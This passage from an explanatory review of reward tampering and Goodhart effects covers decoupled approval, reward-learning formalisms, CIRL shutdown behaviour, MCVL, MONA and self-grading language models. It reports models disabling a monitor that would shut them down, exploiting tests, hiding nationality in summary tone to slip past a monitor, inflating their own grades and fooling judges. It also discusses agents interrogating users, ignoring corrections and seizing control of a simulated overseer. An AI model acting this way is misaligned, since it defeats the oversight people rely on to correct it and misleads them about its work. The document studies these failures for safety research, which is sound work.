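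In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, but they still exploited the tests in 92% of cases. The new instructions removed the reason to interfere with oversight but left the task just as badly specified. The experiment changed the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

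### What this does to the first premise

Decoupled approval supports the first premise, that a change of design can remove the incentive to tamper, but only if "design" includes the training procedure. The method changes only which feedback trains the agent's policy, not how the agent scores futures, if it scores them at all.

Uesato and colleagues also use "incentive" differently, to mean where training pushes the policy and where it ends up. An algorithm is safe in this sense if its average update never lowers the expected approval, or if training converges to the policy with the highest approval. Neither condition describes what the trained agent is trying to do. Training might produce a policy that behaves well in every situation it has met but tampers in an unfamiliar one, and they leave that question open.

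The other half of the premise, that the reward function stays the same, holds for only one of the comparisons in Unlock Door, the one between ordinary and decoupled approval. Both use the same supervisor, who would give the same answer to every query. In the two-action example, switching from ordinary to decoupled approval is enough to reverse the ranking of working and tampering. The fall in tampering from 78% to 6% is not evidence for the premise, because it compares decoupled approval with standard reinforcement learning, and that change replaces the reward with a more informative signal.

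*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) argues that decoupled approval and the current-reward design are two cases of one method. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate" and trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part. Here the delicate part is whatever produces the reward. The current-reward design holds it fixed at its present state, while decoupled approval lets it vary according to an independently drawn action. Both designs remove the path from the agent's action through the reward process to its score. The paper's other examples of delicate things include political beliefs and market prices.

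They add a condition that the earlier work left unstated: the delicate part must be stable enough that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to do harm. They illustrate this with a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the system's incentive to influence users' preferences slowed the change in those preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations shifted them a little, and accurate recommendations shifted them faster by showing users more of what they already liked.

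## When the reward must be learned from people

Decoupled approval leaves planning to a supervisor, who judges one action at a time. A designer may instead want an agent that plans ahead for goals nobody has written down, inferring them from what people say and do. Such an agent has no finished reward function for evaluating possible futures. It learns what to value from evidence from people, and its own actions affect that evidence.

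Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why learning values differs from learning facts. An agent learning new values already has others, which can make it less willing to learn the new ones and more likely to manipulate the learning process if it can.

### Two wireheading problems

Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The easy problem is that a standard agent has an incentive to hack the system that supplies its rewards. Observation-utility agents solve it by scoring plans with their current utility function. The hard problem arises when that function is supposed to capture what a person wants. The designer then has to define "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to, for example by making the person easier to satisfy.

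Tom Everitt matches the easy problem to reward-function tampering and the hard problem to feedback tampering, and thinks input tampering fits neither. The current-reward design deals with the easy problem in one step, but Demski doubted that any single change would deal with the hard one.

### Steering what one learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who is choosing between two careers and will adopt the goal recommended by whichever parent they ask first. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because the choice of which parent to ask had already determined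 it.

Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Whom the child asks | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child adopts | Score under that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function, but the child still asks the mother, accepting a guaranteed loss of 1 to gain 9 from getting the easier goal.

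Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process assigns to reward function R after h.

A learning process is unriggable if no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to learn. In symbols, Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R, summed over all histories h and reward functions R, is the same for every policy π. This must hold from every point in the history onwards.

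A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, so that learning the reward means finding out facts about the world. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible world μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The child's rule for learning can have both properties, one or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

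| The parents' answers, as the child believes | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |

In the middle row, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the choice of parent makes no difference on average. But in the worlds where the parents disagree, the choice determines the child's career. A commenter on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* compares an unriggable process to a medical treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment with no effect on any individual.

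An effect that averages out can still be harmful. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with the reward function for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

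Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so an agent with an uninfluenceable process could also lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability stops an agent from steering what it learns, but doesn't ensure that it learns the right thing.

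### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter proposed an earlier design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. A person or program reports the true utility of the state s, and the agent observes a reward r, which equals that utility unless something has corrupted the signal.

This is not enough by itself. If the agent believes whatever reward it observes, its estimate of the utility of s always equals r, so it values every action exactly as a standard agent would.

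In their chess example, the agent considers two utility functions that both give 0 to a neutral position. The first has probability 2/3 and gives −1 to a loss, while the second has probability 1/3 and gives +1. The agent can set its sensor to always read 1. If it does this and loses, only the second function fits the evidence, so the agent would conclude that losing was the goal. It would therefore score the plan of setting the sensor and losing at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

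The remedy is to allow an action only if two probabilities agree for every reward r in every state s that the action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe r in s. C(r | s) is the probability, given the agent's current beliefs about the utility function, that r is the true utility of s. The two agree when the sensor is accurate. If the agent rigs the sensor and then loses, it is certain to observe 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the true utility, so the rule forbids this plan. Losing with an accurate sensor has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

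Under this rule, the agent's expected belief after an action equals its belief before it, a condition adapted from Armstrong. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. They proved that the value of a permitted action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u.

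The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting it. If a designer had the agent maximize this formula directly, updating C after each reward, the agent's goal would change at every step, and it would have a reason to protect its present goal by refusing to learn.

The rule allows some corruption. Both utility functions give 0 to the neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test there, although the agent has no reason to break the sensor. To make B and C match, the designer also needs some states in which the sensor is certain to be accurate. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 utility functions, two such states were enough. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions as an open question.

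### Learning the intended reward directly

Another option is to have the agent maximize the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*), while still uncertain about Θ*. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The agent starts with a probability for each possible Θ* and updates these probabilities as it receives data D from the user. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), for example, a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot infers it from what the person does.

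The agent can't change Θ*, but it can affect the data. In the causal influence diagram, every path from the data to a reward runs through the agent's later actions, as in A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, so the agent can gain from affecting the data only by making them more informative. As with the reward function of a current-reward agent, the data must be private and reveal nothing about how the world will change, and the rewards must not depend directly on the data.

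A direct learner uses the same beliefs to predict the data and to interpret them. If it expects an action to make the user say "rocks" regardless of what they want, it will give that answer no weight. Value reinforcement learning needs an explicit rule because it predicts and interprets the data with two separate distributions.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user tile as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent visits that tile only if it is on the way. A direct learner can also plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

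The agent still has an incentive to gain information. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and it receives a reward of 1 for delivering the right object and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while delivering after a reliable answer earns 1, so the agent will accept any penalty below 1 to get that answer. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. It would refrain only if it already gave enough weight to reward functions that penalize doing so.

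### When the model of the user is wrong

To update its beliefs, a direct learner needs a likelihood, P(D | Θ*, S, A), which is the probability that the user would provide the data D if Θ* were the intended reward. The agent never observes Θ*, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to specify it.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two advisers, an expert who tells the truth and a fool who always says "rock". Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability each for rocks and diamonds. With the correct likelihood, the fool's answer leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the fool would have said "rock" in either case. If the designer's likelihood treats both advisers as right 90% of the time, the same answer raises the probability of rocks to 90%. Hearing "diamond" from the expert then only brings it back to 50%, although the expert's answer should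 have settled the question. The agent that consults the fool believes it is gathering information and isn't trying to distort its feedback.

Designers of CIRL agents can derive the likelihood by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally to do the intended task. This assumption may fail if the agent has deceived or pressured the user. Other methods allow for people who are uncertain or make mistakes, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that these methods assume a person's policy stays fixed over time. An agent that influences people may well change how they act.

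A wrong likelihood can also make the agent ignore corrections. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a CIRL agent obeys a shutdown command because it takes the command as evidence that being off is better. If it thinks the person is likely to be mistaken, it may carry on. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. People most need a shutdown command when something has gone wrong with the agent. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the guarantees of obedience from earlier work fail if the agent's prior or its model of the possible rewards contains an error, because more evidence then may not lead it to the truth.

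Some errors remain however much data the agent gets. Demski considers an agent that learns what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled. The hypothesis that the goal is "what humans label as building bridges" fits those examples at least as well as the intended hypothesis. Negative examples can't rule it out, because an example that did so would have to be labelled both positive and negative. *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, but the agent would then have to explain its model of the world in terms people understand.

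As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues propose combining direct learning with a TI-ignoring design. The agent ignores future changes to its learning process, so if the learning goes wrong, the agent has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process with one that always returns the current reward function.

### What the reward would have been

A counterfactual reward function avoids the need for a handwritten likelihood. The agent maximizes the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start.

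Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

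The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For each possible world μ, the designer fixes a safe policy and averages over the histories it would produce:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | safe policy, μ) P(R | h), summed over all h.

Armstrong and colleagues tested it in a small grid based on the career example. Money worth 10 to a banker lies next to the starting square on one side, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies on the other. The father is one step away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The safe policy is to walk to the mother, so the right career is by definition the one she would recommend. The standard agent adopts the goal given by the first parent it asks, or weights both goals equally if it asks neither.

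| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

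In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it could predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents because either answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal. The counterfactual agent acts on a predictable answer without asking, and asks the mother when it doesn't know what she would say. The experiment shows the standard agent's failures, but it can't show that the counterfactual method finds the right goal, because the mother's answer is defined as right.

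A counterfactual agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, but it still has an incentive to find out what the safe policy would have led to. To do this, it must be able to learn what causes people's feedback, and those causes must be the same in the actual and imagined worlds. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. For example, suppose the agent finds a harmful shortcut and the user changes the reward function in response. If the safe policy was to stand next to the user, nobody would have discovered the shortcut under that policy, so the agent would ignore the correction.

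### An agent inside its own utility function

Nothing the agent does in the actual world can change what would have happened under the safe policy. But Demski describes a case where an agent may be able to influence even a hypothetical standard. An AI's goal is to do whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The definition of this utility function is fixed, but the AI can't compute it because that would require simulating a whole society. It has to reason about what the society would decide, and it is uncertain about the answer.

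Suppose the imaginary society works out that it exists to make decisions about the real world, and simulates the real world to understand it better. Suppose the simulation contains an exact copy of the AI, which can break out and take control of the society's decisions. The copy makes the same choices as the AI, so if the AI adopts the policy of taking control, the copy will do so, and the society will "decide" on values that are very easy to satisfy.

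The AI has gained influence over the answer because the calculation that defines its goal contains a copy of its own decision. It has done this without altering its utility function or deceiving any real person. An agent with an explicit utility function that it can evaluate wouldn't have this problem, so uncertainty about the function has turned the easy problem back into the hard one.

As a remedy, Demski proposes that the AI ignore any effect of its choice on its estimate of its own utility function, and act as if it could influence only the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent considers what its action causes but not what it merely correlates with. Causal influence diagrams rest on the same idea. A diagram of this case would have no path from the AI's action to the imaginary society's decision, so the conclusion that there is no incentive holds only for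 an agent that ignores such correlations.

### The knowledge of people that removal requires

When the reward must be learned from people, the first premise has no finished reward function to hold constant, so the closest comparison keeps the people and their ways of giving feedback the same. The premise then partly holds. An uninfluenceable design removes the agent's incentive to push the learned reward towards an easier goal, but leaves its incentive to extract information, which may also harm people.

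Both designs require the designer to know something about people. A direct learner needs a likelihood that connects what people do with what they want. A counterfactual agent needs a safe policy under which people's feedback would be trustworthy, and a way to predict that feedback. The designer also has to define the source of the feedback, which in the career example means defining "asking" and "parent", as Armstrong and colleagues point out. They also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle much of this in advance.

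If the designer gets these things wrong, the agent may still have no incentive to steer its learning, but it can learn the wrong goal from bad feedback and then disregard the people who try to correct it. A designer can remove the incentive for reward-function tampering without knowing whether the reward function is any good. But for removing the incentive for feedback tampering to be useful, the designer needs much of the same knowledge about what people want and how they show it that they would need to specify a good proxy.

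## Tests in trained agents

Most of the designs so far assume that the agent judges the future with an exact function. Trained agents usually have only learned estimates, which may be wrong exactly where tampering increases reward. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether judging the future by present standards still works with such estimates. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), is added to an ordinary trial-and-error learner and controls which experiences the agent learns from.

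### Two forecasts for each experience

An experience here is one transition: a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. The learner stores transitions in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If it stumbles on a hack, it stores a transition with a surprisingly high reward, and training on that transition teaches it to repeat the hack. MCVL therefore treats a new transition as a proposed change to the agent:

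1. It copies the agent's networks twice. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other on the buffer plus the new transition. Both train for the same number of steps, between 500 and 10,000 depending on the task.
2. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states, in the real environment or a model of it.
3. It scores both with the agent's current evaluator, which stays frozen during the comparison.
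4. It stores the new transition if the policy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The evaluator has two learned parts. A reward model R̂ predicts the reward for each step, and a value function Q estimates everything that follows the last step. A run of n steps scores

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

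The new transition can change what the second copy learns to do, but not how the evaluator scores the result. MCVL therefore applies the current-reward idea to learning instead of planning. To save time, it usually runs the comparison only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, and stores all other transitions without checking them.

The evaluator first trains on a seed dataset that contains no hacks. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in a version of each task that offered no opportunity to hack. For the simulated robots, they used random movements, which are unlikely to trigger the hack. The evaluator then keeps learning from the transitions that MCVL accepts.

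Like a TI-considering agent, MCVL predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current standards, so it could also resist correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If the seed data had taught the agent to value rocks, MCVL might discard the transitions that could teach it to prefer diamonds.

### The 2ε guarantee

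Suppose the evaluator's estimate of a policy's intended return is never wrong by more than ε. Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL then rejects every transition that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, compared with training without that transition, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

The factor of 2 appears because both estimates can be wrong by up to ε. Suppose ε is 1 and the policy trained without the transition has an intended return of 10. If the policy trained with it has a return of 7, the first estimate is at least 9 and the second is at most 8, so MCVL rejects the transition. If the second policy's return is 8.5, the estimates could be 9 and 9.5, and MCVL might accept a harmful transition. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so each accepted transition in a series could lower the intended return by up to 2ε.

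With an exact model of the environment and enough runs, the evaluator's error is limited by

ε ≤ a(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + bγⁿ,

where a is the largest error of the reward model and b the largest error of the value function. With the usual gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the limit is about 15.7a + 0.21b. A reward model that is wrong by 0.1 could therefore add almost 1.6 to ε.

Both errors are differences from the intended reward, including in the states where the hack happens, so the theorem assumes that the evaluator is roughly right about the hack. Only experiments can show whether training on hack-free data produces such an evaluator.

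### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues used four gridworlds and three simulated robots.

| Task | What the designer wants | How the agent can get unearned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell at the bottom pays a bonus of 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | The penalty depends on a supervisor who is away half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
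| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and no rocks | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus, to imitate an overloaded motion sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running fast with the front end low pays a bonus, to imitate a failing optical sensor |

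The experiments compared MCVL with the same learner without the check, with an "oracle" trained on the intended reward, and with a policy that stopped learning after the seed data. Each method had ten runs per task. The learners without the check hacked the reward, while MCVL finished with about the same intended return as the oracle on all seven tasks. The policy that stopped learning did much worse than the oracle on the robot tasks, so MCVL had learned much more than its seed data taught it. On those tasks, training with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as training without it.

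In the tomato test, MCVL avoided the bucket only when the simulation used for scoring tracked the real tomatoes. As with model-based utility functions, false observations did not mislead the agent because it already had a correct model of the environment's actual state.

Several variations show why the long forecasts matter. Comparing the policy before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour shifts, its value function already assigns the hack a high value. Storing rejected transitions with a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. The penalties discouraged the forecast copies from learning the hack, so the comparison no longer showed what a new hacking transition would lead to.

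The check also failed in some other conditions. When the scored runs were too short, a hacking policy that stood still could outscore a good policy that first had to cross low-reward states. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten made detection less consistent, although the change was purely visual. In Rocks and Diamonds, no policy could remove a rock once it was in the goal area, so comparisons that began from there always gave the same result. Opryshko and colleagues solved this by scoring from the start of the task.

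### The same check stops gaming

Only some of these hacks are tampering. The switch in Rocks and Diamonds changes the reward function, and the bucket falsifies the reward function's input. But collecting the bonus in Box Moving is reward gaming, because the bonus is part of a badly specified reward function. MCVL blocks both this hack and the switch.

Suppose, for illustration, that moving the box up gives a reward of 1 and moving it down gives −1, and that each visit to the bonus cell adds a bonus of 5 but also moves the box down. The observed reward for a visit is then 5 − 1 = 4. The cell gave no bonus in the safe version of the task, so the reward model predicts −1 for a visit. Over ten steps, the evaluator gives a score of 10 to a policy that keeps moving the box up and −10 to one that keeps visiting the bonus cell. MCVL therefore rejects the transition, although the second policy would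 collect an observed reward of 40.

If the seed data had included the bonus, the reward model would have predicted 4 for each visit, and the evaluator would have scored the hacking policy at 40. The observed reward would also have matched the prediction, so MCVL would have stored the transition without running the comparison. Opryshko and colleagues make the same point about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. If the reward model has learned that hitting the targets is valuable, the check will not reject a policy that goes in circles to hit them.

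Two results confirm that the seed data matters more than the kind of hack. In Box Moving, MCVL without seed training did no better than the unprotected learner, but 300 steps of it were enough in every run. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that had no check and kept learning from the predictions of a reward model frozen after the seed training. It matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, including Box Moving.

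The check still helped where the frozen reward model was wrong. In Absent Supervisor, the simpler agent performed worse than the worst oracle run in nine of ten runs. In one run of Ant, the simpler agent exploited errors in the frozen model, so its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. This is an ordinary Goodhart failure in which the learned reward model is the proxy.

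But MCVL doesn't reject every unfamiliar reward. When Opryshko and colleagues moved the bonus in Box Moving to the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every transition. It rejects a reward when pursuing it would lead the agent to do less of what the evaluator already scores highly, whether or not the reward comes from tampering.

This counts against the second premise of the argument for a separate category, that no change in the agent's design removes the other Goodhart effects while the reward function stays the same. In Box Moving, adding MCVL stops the gaming without changing the environment's reward function. A defender of the premise can reply that the agent now judges by a learned substitute without the faulty bonus, which amounts to a better reward function. But the evaluator in Rocks and Diamonds also comes from hack-free data, so if this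 reply is right, MCVL's success against tampering doesn't support the first premise either.

The contrast between the two tasks returns if the agent can consult the actual reward function, including the bonus. A current-reward agent would seek the bonus cell but have no reason to flip the switch. The second premise is therefore more plausible for the exact designs than for agents whose evaluator has learned only from clean data.

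### Cutting the planning horizon

Like decoupled approval, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains the agent myopically. It reinforces each action only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The *MONA* paper uses a causal influence diagram to show that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

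Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then write code that returned a constant to pass it. With MONA, it received a lower observed reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

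In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the biased data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded this by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. The penalty may not explain the hiding, because the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

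The programming hack resembles tampering, since the model writes part of its own evaluation. The loan hack is closer to gaming, because the monitor and the scoring both work as designed. Shortening the horizon removed both hacks without changing the rewards or adding clean data, so the loan task challenges the second premise more directly than Box Moving does. The benefit depends on how many steps the hack takes. MONA doesn't prevent code that lists the expected test answers, because writing it takes only one step. MONA may also prevent good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

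MONA's third task, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. It can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. In the trained-network version, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to none. MONA also worked on an agent that hacked every time at the start, so it doesn't succeed only by steering exploration away from the hack.

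These results used approval computed from a policy that already did the task properly. When *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced it with learned approval, the best agent still never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. In the loan task, the hack returned when approval was based on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model made the final decision, the result served as approval for the summary, and the model learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone.

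### Models that grade themselves

A language model that sets its own reward can tamper with it especially easily. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward was the measured quality of the answer. The tasks were arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles.

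When the grade was the reward, one of the models, Llama 3.1, soon graded its own summaries at about 0.95, while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. Measured quality reached about 0.20 in a third condition, which used an external reward and no self-grading. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the measured quality, reached about 0.92 for summaries when the grade was the reward. When the grade had no effect on the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries, but close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews. Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed the pressure to inflate it, but not the models' overconfidence about summaries.

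The experiment doesn't isolate the kind of design change the first premise describes, because the separated condition also gave the models an accurate reward, which designers often don't have.

A model can also earn inflated grades without controlling the grader. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models to give answers to school mathematics problems that the same models would judge correct. The set-up suppressed written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The wrong answers also fooled models from other developers, and a panel of three still accepted 55% of them when its verdict had to be unanimous. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same inflation with separate, frozen judges.

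Preventing the model from controlling its grade can't fix this, because the judge is a bad proxy that rewards plausible answers. Zhou reduced the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%, and training with this judge as the reward produced no inflation. This fits the second premise, since the remedy improved the proxy without changing the agent's design. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* adds weaker support. In gridworlds, finer credit for individual actions, prompts to explore and a bonus for varied behaviour all failed to close the gap between observed and intended reward.

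### If trained agents don't aim at reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the wireheading problem rests on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. Training uses reward to shape a policy, but the resulting policy need not aim at reward. An agent might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns where rewards come from, further training may do little to make it value reward.

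In a discussion with Turner, Abram Demski agreed that such agents don't seek control of their reward by definition. But Demski thought training can't select against a policy that does aim at the reward process, because a policy with an accurate model of that process will predict its rewards at least as well as any equally competent alternative. Demski also doubted, with low confidence, that the order in which a deep network learns things matters much. Turner replied that an agent that already valued diamonds could set its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward could change what it valued.

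The dispute matters here because designers can change how an agent evaluates futures only if it has some identifiable way of evaluating them. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes agents that have one. Their programmers write a world model, a reward model and a value function as separate parts, so a designer can locate the value function even without being able to interpret it. In a model-free agent, the network may or may not develop planning, and any goal the planning serves may differ from the reward. If the policy doesn't score futures with an explicit function, designers may have no way to implement the current-reward design.

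The designer can still change the training, as in MCVL, MONA and decoupled approval. But *MONA* acknowledges that a policy may carry out multi-step hacks even if its training gave it no incentive to learn them.

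## Whether other Goodhart effects can be removed in the same way

The second premise of the argument for treating tampering as a separate category is that no change in an agent's design removes the other Goodhart effects while the reward function stays the same. Testing this premise means finding out, for each effect, what change in evaluation helps, how much of the failure it removes, and what the designer must know about the true goal to make it. The designer's knowledge matters because a designer who could write the goal down exactly would not need a proxy.

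### Correcting for noise

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the true values U* of the available options follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The proxy is U = U* + X, where the noise X is independent of U* and normal, with mean 0 and variance σ². An agent observes an option's proxy score u and has to calculate the option's expected true value.

By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, given u, is proportional to

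exp(−(v − μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²).

The left factor is larger when v is a common value among the options, and the right factor is larger when little noise is needed to turn v into u. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(v − μ)/τ² = (u − v)/σ²,

and solving for v gives the shrinkage formula:

E[U* | U = u] = μ + s(u − μ), where s = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

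An option therefore keeps only a fraction s of its lead over the average. Suppose an agent chooses between plans with μ = 50 and τ = σ = 10, so s = 100/200 = 0.5.

| Plan | Proxy score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 55 |

An agent that takes the proxy at face value expects 80 from plan A and gets 65 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this shortfall occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an option whose value was overestimated. In their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s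 Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect weakens as the true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their simulations.

Their remedy is to choose the option with the highest expected true value, as in the right-hand column above. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this leaves no disappointment on average. Whatever estimates the agent sees, the corrected score of the option it picks is that option's expected true value, so on average the true value matches the score.

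But if the noise is equally large for every option, the correction doesn't change the choice. The corrected score goes up whenever the proxy score does, so plan A comes first in both columns. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses among three plans drawn from this distribution. On average, the winning plan has a proxy score of 62.0 but is worth 56.0, while the best of the three plans is worth 58.5. The correction removes the disappointment of 6.0, but the agent still loses 2.5 on average by sometimes picking the wrong plan. No other way of evaluating the same scores would recover that loss, because the scores don't contain enough information to always identify the best plan.

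### When some measurements are noisier than others

The correction can improve the choice when the noise differs between options. Suppose plan A's score of 80 comes from a rough measurement with σ = 20, and plan B's score of 70 comes from a careful one with σ = 5. Then s is 0.2 for plan A and 0.8 for plan B, and the corrected scores are 56 and 66. The agent switches to plan B and gains 10 on average.

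A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was labeled 50, and its label was known to be exact. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to about 20, and the highest of them was 60. All nine held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label got five fewer coins than the exactly labeled box held.

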